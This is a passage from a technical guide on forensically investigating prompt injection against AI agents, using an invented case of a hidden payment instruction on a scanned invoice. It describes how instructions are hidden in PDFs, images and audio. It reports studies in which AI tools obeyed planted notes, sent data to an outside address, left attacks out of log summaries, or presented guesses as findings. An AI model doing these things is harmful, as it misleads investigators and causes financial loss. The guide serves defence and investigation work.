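| Plain SHA-256 hash | Yes | Yes |
| Hash with a secret company key | Not without the key | Yes |
| Hash with a random value, deleted with the file | No | No |

The keyed hash is usually the best choice for invoices, where it is useful to recognise a copy from another victim. The random value is better for passports and medical letters. A perceptual hash should be deleted with the file, because it describes roughly what the picture looked like.

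The other fields in the entry are often a bigger problem than the hash. The invented record includes the sender's address and an employee number. If those are inside the chain, the operator can't remove them without breaking it. The operator should store them separately, encrypted with their own deletable keys, and put only a keyed or randomised hash of them in the chain.

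## How does an investigator find the file that carried the attack?

In the invented invoice case, the real supplier writes on 20 April that it never received its March payment. The company finds that the money went to account 50718264, which the supplier doesn't recognise. The investigator starts from this payment and works back to the input that may have led to it. If the company keeps the full record of 6 March for 180 days, its copy of the PDF will last until 2 September.

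### Saving the records first

The company suspends scheduled deletion and blocks the payment tool. It then copies the logs, stored files, settings and saved notes before anyone tries to repair the assistant. Blocking one tool is safer than restarting the program, because a restart can delete evidence. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied OpenClaw, one of the agents whose logs Pirch and colleagues tampered with. They read its code and compared copies of its disk before and after each action, and found that OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when it starts, so an employee who restarts the agent to see whether the problem recurs could erase the runtime log of the attack.

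The product's own folders are worth searching even when the log contains no files. OpenClaw, for example, saves incoming pictures and voice notes in a folder and writes each file's location into the conversation transcript. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so its contents remain. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for investigating AI systems, also notes that such systems may store inputs after processing them.

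Investigators of ordinary computers first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this rule to AI systems. Its list starts with the memory of the chips running the model, then the complete input assembled for the model, which would include any page images. Logs, document stores and the agent's memory come later, and the model's training data comes last. The table applies the same rule to the invented case.

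| Evidence | State on 20 April | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Page images made by the provider | Probably deleted by 5 April | Ask anyway, in case the provider kept flagged inputs for longer |
| The assistant's saved notes | May change in any session | Copy them the same day |
| The email on the mail server | Anyone with access to the mailbox can delete it | Export the whole message, including its technical headers |
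| The company's log and stored PDF | Expire on 2 September | Suspend deletion and make a copy |
| The payment service's record | Held by another company | Request a copy |

*When the AI lies to its own logs*, a blog post for security teams, estimates that relevant data expires within seven to thirty days in many AI deployments. It cites no survey, but the range fits the 30-day default on Google Cloud. The supplier complained 45 days after the assistant read the PDF, so a company with such settings would already have lost its log.

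### Chain of custody and existing guidance

The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 covers how to identify, collect and preserve digital evidence. SP 800-86, from the US standards institute NIST, describes how to collect, examine, analyse and report it. Both apply to any stored file, including a PDF. The investigator leaves the original untouched, works on a copy, and keeps a chain of custody, which records who had access to the evidence, when and why. For example, an entry might state that an analyst copied a PDF on 21 April at 09:10 to examine page 2, and that the copy's hash matched the hash logged in March.

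A hash can show that a file was changed but not who changed it. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats identifying that person as a separate task and assigns it to digital signatures, with each person signing for what they did. It also cites reviews that found many proposals to keep custody records on a blockchain never got beyond laboratory prototypes.

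According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the established guidance doesn't describe in detail the kinds of evidence that AI systems add, such as prompts, retrieved documents and tool-call records. It also fits poorly when someone else holds the evidence. An investigator can re-examine a preserved disk, but a provider may have updated or withdrawn the model since the incident. They call for a verifiable, dated record of which model version, settings and retrieved material produced a given action, which they say providers don't yet supply in any standard form. The processed input also needs its own custody record, because custody of the PDF doesn't cover the page images made from it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their own procedure as a first attempt that nobody has tested on a set of real investigations.

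### From the payment back to the model's input

The investigator uses the payment service's reference, p-90313, to find the tool call that changed the account number, then lists everything in the model's input at that moment: the system prompt, the employee's request, the PDF, any notes or documents the assistant loaded, and the results of earlier tool calls. The list has to include even material that seems irrelevant, because any of it can contain a hidden instruction.

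The next step is to search each item for the values in the tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, explains that the order of events doesn't establish where a value came from. A simple log may show that an agent opened a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. In the invented case, the number 50718264 isn't in the employee's request or the text of page 1. The investigator also searches for the number with spaces, written out in words, and split into parts. If no text contains it, a picture or recording becomes a more likely source.

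Software can help with longer logs. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a suspicious tool call and finds the user request that came before it. A language model reads the agent's reasoning records to work out what each tool call was based on. The program then checks whether the request allowed each call's action, target and conditions, and follows the unauthorised calls back until it reaches material from outside.

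AgentTracer was tested on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with records of 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. In 94% of cases, it identified the exact log line where the malicious content entered. On a separate set of 100 attacks, its accuracy was again 94%, compared with 70% for Codex and 69% for OpenClaw, which searched the raw logs without this method. These figures apply to attacks written in ordinary language. All the attacks had succeeded, whereas a real investigator doesn't know at first whether an attack took place.

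The invented case would be difficult for AgentTracer. It recognises outside material by the tool call that fetched it, but the company's software put the PDF straight into the model's input. It also depends on records of the model's reasoning, and Gruber and Hilgert found that some providers return only a summary. When a user asks an agent to pay a bill, AgentTracer accepts the payee and amount from the bill. It should flag a change to the supplier's stored account, but it might treat a single payment to a false account printed on the invoice as authorised.

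### Earlier sessions and shared documents

An instruction may have entered the system long before 6 March, through a saved note or a document that several people can edit. Gruber and Hilgert describe how this would work in OpenClaw, which tells its agent to read the two most recent daily memory files at the start of a session and inserts a longer-term memory file into the system prompt. OpenClaw doesn't store the complete input that results. An investigator can partly reconstruct an old memory file from the edits in the transcript, but the transcript doesn't include changes that a person made outside the agent.

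The investigator has to trace each note to the session in which the assistant wrote it, and then to the files the model received in that session. *AttnTrace* (2025) presents a tool for finding the planted texts behind an agent's action. One test placed three malicious texts in the memory of a healthcare agent, which retrieved 50 texts at a time. Such a tool could identify a suspicious note, but the investigator needs the log to connect the note to the picture or recording it came from. Yao and colleagues also tried AgentTracer on 45 attacks that spanned sessions. It found the entry point in more than 85% of them, though they consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

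Sometimes no single item contains the whole instruction. In a test of another tracing tool, *PromptLocate* (2025) split an instruction across three consecutive product reviews. An attacker could do the same with three invoices, so the investigator should also read related files together.

### Ranking the candidates

Suppose that on 6 March the assistant in our example also loaded the company's payment guide and a saved note, "Supplier asks for prompt payment". According to the log, the note came from a voice message. The investigator ranks the possible sources of the attack by who could have written them and when they reached the assistant.

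| Rank | Candidate | Who could have written it | When it reached the assistant | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Page 2 of the PDF | Someone outside the company | 26 seconds before the account change | No text layer, and no filter examined it |
| 2 | The voice message behind the note | Someone outside the company | 27 February | The transcript contains no account number |
| 3 | Page 1 of the PDF | Someone outside the company | 26 seconds before the account change | The extracted text contains the old account number |
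| 4 | The payment guide | Three employees | 12 January | No edits since January, and no account number |

Timing is useful but can mislead. If the assistant paid this supplier correctly on 2 March, with the note already in memory, that is evidence that the voice message did not carry the attack, though an instruction can be written to take effect later. Yao and colleagues found that AgentTracer's accuracy in finding the entry point fell from 91% to 74% when it connected tool calls only by their order in time. The ranking is therefore a guide to which files to inspect first, and a low rank is no reason to delete a file.

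### Inspecting an image

The investigator starts by rebuilding the processed input, because resizing can reveal or remove text. If the log has a hash of that input, the investigator checks the rebuilt version against it. The invented log has no hash for the page images, so the investigator renders page 2 at several plausible sizes and notes that these are approximations.

The investigator next changes the contrast. Brightness in an ordinary image runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. Pale letters at 250 on a white page differ from the background by only 5 steps, which a person easily misses. Software can stretch the range from 245 to 255 over the full scale, which increases the difference to about 128 steps and makes the letters clear. The investigator repeats this for dark areas and for the red, green and blue channels separately, and views any transparent areas against both a black and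 a white background.

A person then transcribes the page before seeing the OCR result, so that the result doesn't influence what they notice. The investigator enlarges every area where the two readings differ. In the invented case, the person and the OCR both miss a line at the foot of the scan until the contrast is changed. The line contains a request to replace the supplier's account with 50718264.

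If neither reading finds anything, the file may still have carried the attack through small pixel changes or wordless symbols. The attack may also have worked without an instruction. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instructions, which the model follows, from false claims, which it treats as true. An invoice with a false account number in normal black type contains nothing hidden, but it could cause the same loss as a hidden instruction.

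### Inspecting a PDF

For a PDF, the main test is to compare the text layer with the rendered page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a program that does this one block of text at a time. It finds the block's area on the page, renders that area as an image, runs OCR on it, and lists words that are in the text layer but missing from the image. Before rendering, it enlarges the page area and turns on all the layers, so that it includes text outside the page or in a hidden layer. Murray found that ChatGPT could read text outside the page boundaries that an ordinary extraction program missed. PhantomLint caught the hidden text in all 26 documents made for the test, which covered nine ways of hiding text.

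PhantomLint raised a false alarm on about one document in 1,100, largely because it compares only passages with suspicious wording. Its default list has ten phrases, mostly about academic reviews and job applications, and a sentence about a bank account might not resemble any of them. An investigator with a handful of suspect files can skip this filter and compare all the text. That will produce many more differences to check by hand, especially in scanned documents, where the text layer contains OCR errors.

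The investigator also has to look for words that appear on the page but not in the text layer. PhantomLint doesn't do this, so it would find nothing on page 2 of the invented invoice, which has no text layer. The investigator inspects that page as an image. Layers, comments, form fields, attached files and earlier saved versions each need a separate check, which for an attached file depends on its format.

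An investigator should keep the PDF's structure as well as its text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) warn in *CrackedPDFs* that reducing a PDF to plain text discards the positions, fonts and drawing settings that show someone meant to hide a passage. Their detector, which uses both the structure and the text, correctly classified 95.9% of 1,946 files, half with hidden instructions and half harmless but made to resemble them. PromptGuard, a filter that received only the extracted text, missed many of the attacks. All the files were generated for the benchmark, and *CrackedPDFs* doesn't claim that the detector would be as reliable on real documents.

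If the text matches the page, the PDF may still contain pixel changes in a picture or a visible false claim. The investigator's rendering program may also draw the page differently from the provider's, so a match rules out hidden text only for the programs and settings that the investigator tried.

### Inspecting a recording

The investigator first listens to the original audio, then to a version with the sample rate and number of channels that the model received. Quiet passages need amplifying, and headphones make it easier to hear a second voice behind the main one. The investigator can then transcribe both versions with several speech recognisers and listen again wherever the transcripts differ.

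A spectrogram is a picture of a recording, with time running from left to right, pitch from bottom to top, and brightness showing loudness. Speech appears as stacked, curving bands. A second set of bands beneath the main voice suggests another speaker. A strong signal at a pitch too high to hear could become audible after faulty resampling.

Separating the channels can isolate a hidden voice. If the left channel contains speech s and a quieter voice h, and the right channel contains only s, then

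left − right = (s + h) − s = h

so subtracting one channel from the other leaves the hidden voice alone. A model that receives the average of the two gets s + h/2, with the hidden voice at half its original strength. If both channels contain the same mixture, subtraction removes everything and reveals nothing.

Sounding clean is weak evidence that a recording is harmless. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) covers instructions that are laid over ordinary speech and that people hear as harmless noise. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) prints spectrograms of altered sound and music beside the clean versions. An investigator usually has no clean version to compare with, so a slight change is hard to tell from background noise or compression. In the invented case, the investigator finds nothing suspicious in the voice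 message and moves it well below the PDF on the list, but the company keeps the recording.

### Measuring the spread

The company now needs to know who else received the file. The investigator searches for exact copies first, then for similar files, and finally for anything from the same source. The results in the table are invented.

| Search | Result | What it misses | What it finds by mistake |
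|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash of the PDF | 2 more copies, forwarded by a colleague | Any copy that someone changed or saved again | Practically nothing |
| Perceptual hash of page 2 | 64 similar scans, 3 of them with the hidden instruction | Cropped, rotated or deliberately altered copies | 61 ordinary invoices with the same layout |
| Sender, mail server and account number | 12 emails, 1 with a different malicious file | Files sent from another address with another account number | Genuine emails from the supplier |

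The false matches in the second search come from the shared invoice template. Two random 64-bit hashes differ in 10 bits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons, so chance alone would produce less than one match on average in a search through 36 million pictures.

To estimate how often the search misses altered copies of the malicious scan, the investigator can resave, resize and crop the scan in 20 ways and count how many versions the search finds. To estimate how often it matches the wrong files, they can run it on 200 invoices known to be harmless and count the matches. If the search finds 14 of the 20 versions and wrongly matches 30 of the 200 invoices, a stricter limit on what counts as a match would reduce the false matches but probably also find fewer of the altered copies. For a serious fraud, it is usually better to accept more false matches and check them by hand.

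The third search finds files that look nothing like the first one. The account number may be the best search term, because it is easier for an attacker to change a picture than to open another bank account. The payment service can search its records for other suppliers whose account number was changed to 50718264, even if the file that caused the change is gone.

A copy of the file in a mailbox could do harm through the assistant only if a model read it. The investigator should therefore separately count the file's recipients, the sessions in which a model read it, and the sessions in which a harmful action followed.

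### The same case with a text-only log

Suppose instead that the company's log kept only typed messages and tool calls.

| Step | With the full record | With a text-only log |
|---|---|---|
| Save the records | Logs, notes and files | Logs and notes |
| Find the harmful tool call | Found, with the new account number | Found, if the log includes the values |
| List the model's inputs | PDF, note, guide and request | **Stops here:** the request is the only input listed |
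| Inspect the candidates | Hidden line found on page 2 | No file to inspect |
| Measure the spread | Three searches | Only the account number to search for |

The investigator may be able to restart the search from the mail server. If the accounts department received 140 PDFs in the first week of March, the investigator could inspect them all and might find the hidden line. But the log couldn't confirm that the assistant had read that PDF. If the log also contained the text of page 1, the investigator could identify the invoice, but could inspect it only if the email still existed.

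### Handling the stored file safely

A malicious file is still dangerous after it has been saved as evidence. If the investigator emails a malicious PDF to a colleague whose mailbox has an AI assistant, the assistant may read it and follow the hidden instruction. Shared drives and chat services can have similar assistants. A password-protected archive keeps most automatic software from reading the file, as long as the investigator sends the password separately. The written report needs the same care if it quotes the hidden instruction, because an assistant may follow the quoted text too.

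The investigator opens the file on a computer with no network connection and no access to payment tools or company mail. PDFs can contain links and program code, which could reveal the investigation by connecting to the attacker's address. Uploading the invoice to a public scanning service could also reveal the investigation, and would disclose the supplier's data.

AI tools for examining evidence need particular care because the suspect may have written the files the tools read. Breitinger and colleagues planted notes on disk images and asked a small model, Gemma 4 12B, to examine them through the forensic program Autopsy. In one run, the model accepted a note's claim that two photographs of rhinoceroses showed triceratopses. It couldn't see the photographs because the connection to Autopsy returned files only as text. In other runs, it wrote a false error report to the examiner's computer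 and contacted an outside address. It had identified the note as a possible attack before following the instruction to contact the address.

Each demonstration was run only once, and in wider tests the attacks worked less often on larger models. When the researchers gave the model the photographs themselves, it detected that the note contradicted them. For the same reason, an AI tool that examines the invented PDF should receive the page images as well as the extracted text. Network isolation would have stopped the outside contact, and restricted permissions would have stopped the false report, but neither would have corrected the conclusion about the photographs.

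Text logs can mislead an AI tool in the same way, because attackers choose some of what a log records, such as the web address they request or the user name they try. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with GPT-4o mini. They generated 200 log entries for each of three tasks: classifying an entry, summarising it and recommending a response. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, and the researchers added text to those entries meant to make the model overlook them. They tried four kinds of text against four levels of protection. The table gives the success rates for the most effective text in each of two tasks, and the average over all the tests.

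| Protection | Classifying, with a false claim of authority | Summarising, with imitated log formatting | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Labelled fields and a warning that they are untrusted | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Labels, warning and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Labels, warning and a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions never worked in the classification task, so a company that tests only for those would overestimate its protection. The summaries are more worrying for an investigator, because a reader who hasn't seen the original entry can't notice that an attack was left out or played down. Without protection, all the successful attacks in the table's second column produced summaries of this kind, and none of those summaries labelled the attack as harmless outright.

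Pandey and Bhujang used one small, older model and artificial logs without images or recordings, so the percentages may not apply to current tools. They recommend that the model cite the fields that support any conclusion that something is harmless, and that a person review important decisions. If an AI tool reports "nothing suspicious on page 2" of the invented PDF, it should include the page image it examined and the words it found there, so that the investigator can check both. Breitinger and colleagues also suggest giving the tool a known, harmless test instruction before it sees any evidence. If the tool follows that instruction, the investigator shouldn't let it read the PDF.

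## How can an investigator show that the file caused the action?

In the invented invoice case, the investigator has found an instruction on page 2 to send payments to account 50718264, and the log contains a tool call that changed the payment account to that number. This doesn't yet prove that the instruction caused the change, because many hidden instructions have no effect on models and there are other possible causes. An employee could have asked for the change earlier in the session, the voice message behind the saved note could contain the same number, or the assistant could have confused two suppliers' records.

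A random eight-digit number would match the one on page 2 about once in 100 million times, so the model almost certainly copied it from its input. If the investigator has the complete input and the number appears only in the scan, there are few other explanations. But many harmful actions leave no such match. An assistant that deletes a record or pays a genuine invoice twice could be following a hidden instruction or making an ordinary mistake, and the tool call would look the same either way.

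*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can separate a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. The paper says any claim that something in an agent's history caused an action should rest on a replay in which only that thing changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that, on a benchmark of failed runs, the best AI judge working without a replay picked the responsible step only about 14% of the time.

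### The replay test

Suppose the provider still offers the same model version, and the company archived the text of the system prompt (the invented record has only its hash). The investigator restores everything the model received at 10:42 on 6 March, in the same order, and replaces the payment tool with a stand-in that records each requested change and returns a normal reply without touching a real account. The investigator then runs the assistant 20 times with each of three inputs. The results below are invented.

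| Input | Runs | Runs that changed the account to 50718264 |
|---|---|---|
| The original PDF | 20 | 14 |
| No PDF | 20 | 0 |
| The same PDF with the hidden line painted over | 20 | 0 |

Removing the PDF is a weak test on its own, because without an invoice the assistant has nothing to pay and may never use the payment tool. A better test uses a clean copy, in which the suspect line is painted over but the supplier, the amount and the rest of the scan stay the same. Saving the edited scan can destroy small pixel changes, so the investigator should also resave the original without editing it and check that the attack still works. If the attack used pixel changes instead of a visible line, an older invoice from the same supplier can serve as the clean file.

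Changing the hidden number gives a more specific result. If the investigator replaces it with 61820375 and the assistant then enters 61820375, the number in the tool call must have come from that line.

The replay should restart just before the model received the file. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this principle to search agents by deleting one document from a list of ten and reusing the logged steps up to that point. Restarting later can spoil the test. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may repeat an attack after someone removes the malicious text, because its own earlier reasoning still supports the action. A replay without the PDF therefore also has to leave out any reasoning or saved note that came from it.

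### What the numbers mean

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such an uneven split if the hidden line made no difference. In that case, the 14 account changes would have fallen at random among the 40 runs with the original and the clean copy. The chance that all 14 would be among the 20 runs with the original is

C(20, 14) / C(40, 14) = 38,760 / 23,206,929,840 ≈ 0.0000017

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the one-sided p-value. An investigator who tested forty invoices should multiply it by 40 to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm, which still gives only 0.00007.

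The assistant made the change in none of the 20 runs without the hidden line, but the true rate for such runs could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no change in 20 runs is (1 − r)²⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 14%. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to 1% would take about 300 such runs with no change.

The p-value also isn't the probability that the line caused the change on 6 March. If the replay rates also applied on that day, this probability is at least

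(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

where r₁ is the rate with the line and r₀ the rate without it. With 70% and the upper limit of 14%, the result is 80%. With 70% and 1%, it is about 99%. For an action without a distinctive value such as an account number, the additional clean runs are well worth their cost.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Twenty runs with the same random seed may just repeat one result. An assistant that saves notes could also carry the attack from one run into the next, so each run needs a fresh copy of the memory. The investigator should choose the number of runs and define success before starting, because stopping as soon as a difference appears exaggerates it. Alternating between the original and the clean copy reduces the risk that a model update during the test affects only one of them. The statistics can't establish that the replayed system is the same as the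 one that ran on 6 March.

The file may still be the cause even if no account changes occur in a replay. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing in all 20 runs. If the clean copy never leads to a change, the original file must lead to one in at least 5 of 20 runs for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

### When two files are involved

Removing one file at a time can mislead an investigator if an attacker repeats an instruction or splits it.

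| Where the instruction is | Remove one file | Keep only one file |
|---|---|---|
| Complete in one file | The action stops only if that file is gone | The action happens only with that file |
| Complete in both files | The action still happens | The action happens with either file |
| Split between them | The action stops whichever file is gone | The action happens with neither file |

In the second case, removing any one file makes it appear to have had no effect, while in the third, each file appears to be the whole cause. For shared causes, Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages the effect of each step over many combinations of the others. In an artificial example where two steps had to fail together, they received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step received almost zero. An investigator could apply the same method to files, but forty invoices have about a trillion combinations,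 so only a sample could be tested.

### What can break a replay

An agent may behave differently when rerun, even if nothing has changed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office in which they could restore any earlier moment of an agent's run. Before changing anything, they repeated every recorded action and checked that each response matched the original byte for byte. To measure whether a different action would have rescued a failed run, they restarted the run with that action and, as a placebo, with the original one, continuing each version five times. They discarded 40 of 143 candidate runs because the outcome wasn't stable enough after a restart. Their hardest tasks include QR codes, photographed forms and handwriting, so the method can work with images. But they studied honest mistakes, not attacks, in an environment they controlled completely.

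An investigator should compare an unedited replay with the logged steps of the original run, because restored copies can agree with each other and still differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final result of the task was the same throughout, so checking only final results would have missed the problem.

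The table matches common problems with the recorded fields that help.

| Problem | Fields that help | What they can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| The provider has updated or retired the model | The exact model version | A version name can't bring back a retired model |
| Random sampling changes the answer | Temperature, seed and other settings | Hosted models can still vary, so many runs are necessary |
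| The provider now preprocesses the file differently | The processed input, or its hash and the recipe | A hash can't restore page images that the provider never returned |
| A web page has changed | The stored copy and the logged tool results | The agent may open a page that it didn't open before |
| A tool would move money or send email | The logged values and results, for use in a stand-in | The stand-in has no logged reply to a new request |
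| The software, system prompt or saved notes have changed | Archived software, the full prompt and the record of memory updates | A hash can confirm a recovered prompt but can't recreate it |

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next token, doesn't guarantee the same answer each time. Shah explains that rounding in the provider's calculations can depend on how many requests its computers process together, and that some current models don't let customers set the temperature. A local model repeated its answers exactly when it used a fixed seed and handled one request at a time. Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools, and the method doesn't cover tools with real effects.

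If the investigator can't see how the file was preprocessed, they can compare the replay's token count with the logged count. A match doesn't prove that the preprocessing was the same, because two different page images can have the same number of tokens.

The file's position and label matter too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers relabelled a wrong claim from the model's own reasoning as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models then openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often, even though the wording was identical. Pasting an attachment's text into the employee's message would therefore test a different situation.

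### Tracing an output to parts of the input

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input influenced an output. They can help choose which files to replay, or provide weaker evidence when a full replay is impossible. Kim and colleagues use a removal score:

score = log P(action | complete input) − log P(action | input without the part)

Suppose removing the PDF lowers the probability of the account change from 70% to 0.1%, while removing the employee's request lowers it only to 60%. With natural logarithms, the PDF scores about 6.6 and the request about 0.15. Kim and colleagues treat an action as suspicious when outside text has more influence than the user's request. A low score for the request alone isn't enough, because ordinary errors can also cause one. They designed the method to stop attacks as they happen, and they save time by calculating the scores with a smaller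 model.

*AttriGuard* (2026) similarly judges a tool call by its cause instead of searching for text that looks malicious. According to *AgentSentry* (2026), AttriGuard reruns the agent after weakening outside material's control over it. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) measures how changes to a model's internal values shift its preference from one tool to another. All of this work concerns attacks through text.

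*PromptLocate* finds injected instructions without access to the original model, so a company can use it on files sent to a hosted service. It does well on most benchmarks, but it recovered only 73% of the injected words in a set of tasks based on the chat service Slack. An investigator can use its output to decide which words to paint over to make a clean copy, but the output doesn't show whether the model acted on those words.

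*AttnTrace* instead uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when writing the next. It compares methods on a long document containing the same instruction five times. Removing one passage at a time worked badly, as expected when the other copies remain. *TracLLM* (2025), an earlier method that searches through combinations of passages, worked much better but took several minutes per case.

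*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested image attacks that use small pixel changes. Blanking out a few neighbouring image tokens at a time made little difference at most positions, but a few narrow groups of tokens were essential to the attack. The paper's method finds these tokens from gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's internal state is to each token. An investigator could use this to decide which part of a scan to examine when the scan contains no readable words. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows an image's influence through the model's written reasoning to its answer.

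Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) extended attribution to audio and video in *OmniTrace*. Their method adds up the attention from each sentence of an answer to an image or to a second of sound or video. To test it, they replaced the seconds it identified with silence or black frames of the same length, so that the timing of everything afterwards stayed the same. An investigator could prepare a clean recording the same way. The test covered ordinary questions about recordings, videos and documents, but no attacks.

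| Method | Tested on | Reported result | Cost per case | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PromptLocate* | Text attacks | Precision and recall of 0.95 to 1.00 on its main benchmark | About 11 seconds, or 5.8 on a faster chip | None to the original model |
| *AttnTrace* | Text attacks | Precision 0.96 to 0.99, recall 0.78 to 0.85 | 19 to 44 seconds | Attention weights |
| *TracLLM*, in the same comparison | Text attacks | Precision 0.94 to 0.98, recall 0.77 to 0.84 | 359 to 645 seconds | Output probabilities |
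| Removing one passage at a time, in the same comparison | Text attacks | Precision 0.17 to 0.21, recall 0.13 to 0.18 | 182 to 464 seconds | Output probabilities |
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues | Image attacks | Attack success close to zero after masking | One pass forward and back through the model | Model weights |
| Yan and colleagues | Images, audio and video, without attacks | 77% to 96% of the effect of removing one part at a time, on one model | No extra passes, against 16 to 41 for removal | Attention weights |

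Precision is the share of flagged text that is malicious, and recall is the share of malicious text that the method flags. PromptLocate counts words while AttnTrace counts passages, so their scores aren't directly comparable. None of these methods has a published result for tracing an attack through audio.

The main obstacle for the invented company is that its provider doesn't give customers access to the model's weights or attention. *AttnTrace* suggests using an open model as a stand-in. This is reasonable for an instruction in plain words, because many models would respond to it similarly, but it is much less reliable for pixel changes that an attacker calculated for one particular model.

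### The model's written reasoning

If the saved reasoning contains "The invoice gives new bank details, so I will update the supplier's account", the investigator has good reason to examine the invoice first. If the reasoning instead attributes the change to the employee, whose request contained no account number, the model may have confused text in the file with an instruction from its user.

But Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its output. When Yan and colleagues asked the model Qwen2.5-Omni to cite its evidence, only 38% of its answers about audio contained a valid citation. Of 120 answers that gave a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions. Hiding the seconds OmniTrace selected affected the answers 3.1 times as much as hiding the ones the model cited, though for another model, the video seconds it cited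 mattered more than OmniTrace's selection. Asking for citations also lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%, so a request for explanations can change the behaviour under investigation.

An attacker can also manipulate the model's explanation, for example with a hidden instruction to attribute the change to the employee. This makes the model's reasoning least trustworthy in the cases where an investigator most needs it. Asking the assistant in April why it changed the account would give even weaker evidence, because the model has no memory of the decision and would produce a new explanation from whatever transcript it receives.

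### Right answers without evidence

An AI tool that reads the logs can name the right source without having evidence for it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using saved logs from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank in which agents carry out tasks and attackers can add text to documents or transaction descriptions. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before each tool call, the agents had to write a short explanation and list the inputs they relied on, using labels such as "in-3".

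The researchers selected 64 cases with a specific value to trace, such as an account number. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the logs and answered three questions about each case:

- Does the value appear in the user's request?
- Which earlier outside records contain it?
- Which of those records did the agent cite?

In one case, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited the label "in-3". The log showed that the number was on the bill, but there was no table linking labels to records. A reader therefore couldn't establish that "in-3" meant the bill, so the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

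The table was necessary in 28 of the 64 cases.

| Result in the 28 cases | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers without the table | 26 | 21 |
| Of these, answers that were nevertheless right | 22 | 12 |
| Supported answers with the table | 24 | 21 |
| Unsupported answers with the table | 4 | 5 |

Sonnet found every record containing the value in all 64 cases, so its unsupported answers didn't come from failed searches. It guessed the missing link, usually correctly, and presented the guess as a finding. Agreement between the models didn't show that an answer was supported, since in 11 cases they gave the same correct but unsupported answer. Replacing the labels with random ones reduced Luna's unsupported answers from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels in the table gave the justified answer in all 64 cases,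 including those where the evidence was insufficient.

The agents' explanations didn't help the models find where a value came from. When Yun and colleagues added them to the tool logs, Luna found all the right records in 55 cases, down from 60, and Sonnet in 63, down from 64. Earlier in the project, they planned attacks that would make an agent blame a harmless input, but none of the attack texts reached an agent, so the effect is untested.

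They also tried one removal test, running a suspicious case twice unchanged and twice without the suspected text. The harmful action didn't recur in any of the four runs, so the test couldn't show whether the text had caused it. Two runs without a harmful action are compatible with a true rate of up to 78%.

All the inputs were text, and the bank was simulated. The study shows that models can make this error often under these conditions, but it doesn't show how often the error affects real investigations. Images would be harder to investigate, because a program can't search the pixels of a scan for an account number. The log would need to link the agent's label to the stored page, and link the investigator's transcription to the place on that page where the number appears.

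### How strong a conclusion the records allow

An investigator's wording should match the available records. Each row in this scale requires the records in the rows above it as well.

| Conclusion | Meaning in the invented case | Additional records required |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with | Page 2 asks for the change that the assistant made | The original file and the tool call with its values |
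| Received by the model | The line was legible in the model's input when it made the tool call | The entry linking the file to the request, and the processed input or a verified way to rebuild it |
| Most likely source | Nothing else in the input asked for the change or contained the number | The complete input, including earlier messages, notes, documents and tool results |
| Reproduced on a similar system | The line leads a similar system to make the change, and a clean copy doesn't | The system prompt, software, settings, and the position and label of each file |
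| Shown by replay | The original system makes the change much more often with the line than without it | The exact model version, still available, and an unedited replay that matches the logged steps |

The company in the invented case has the right model version but not the provider's page images, so its replay can show only that the PDF causes the change when the provider processes it now. The investigator should report the result as "reproduced on a similar system" unless the provider confirms that its preprocessing hasn't changed since 6 March.
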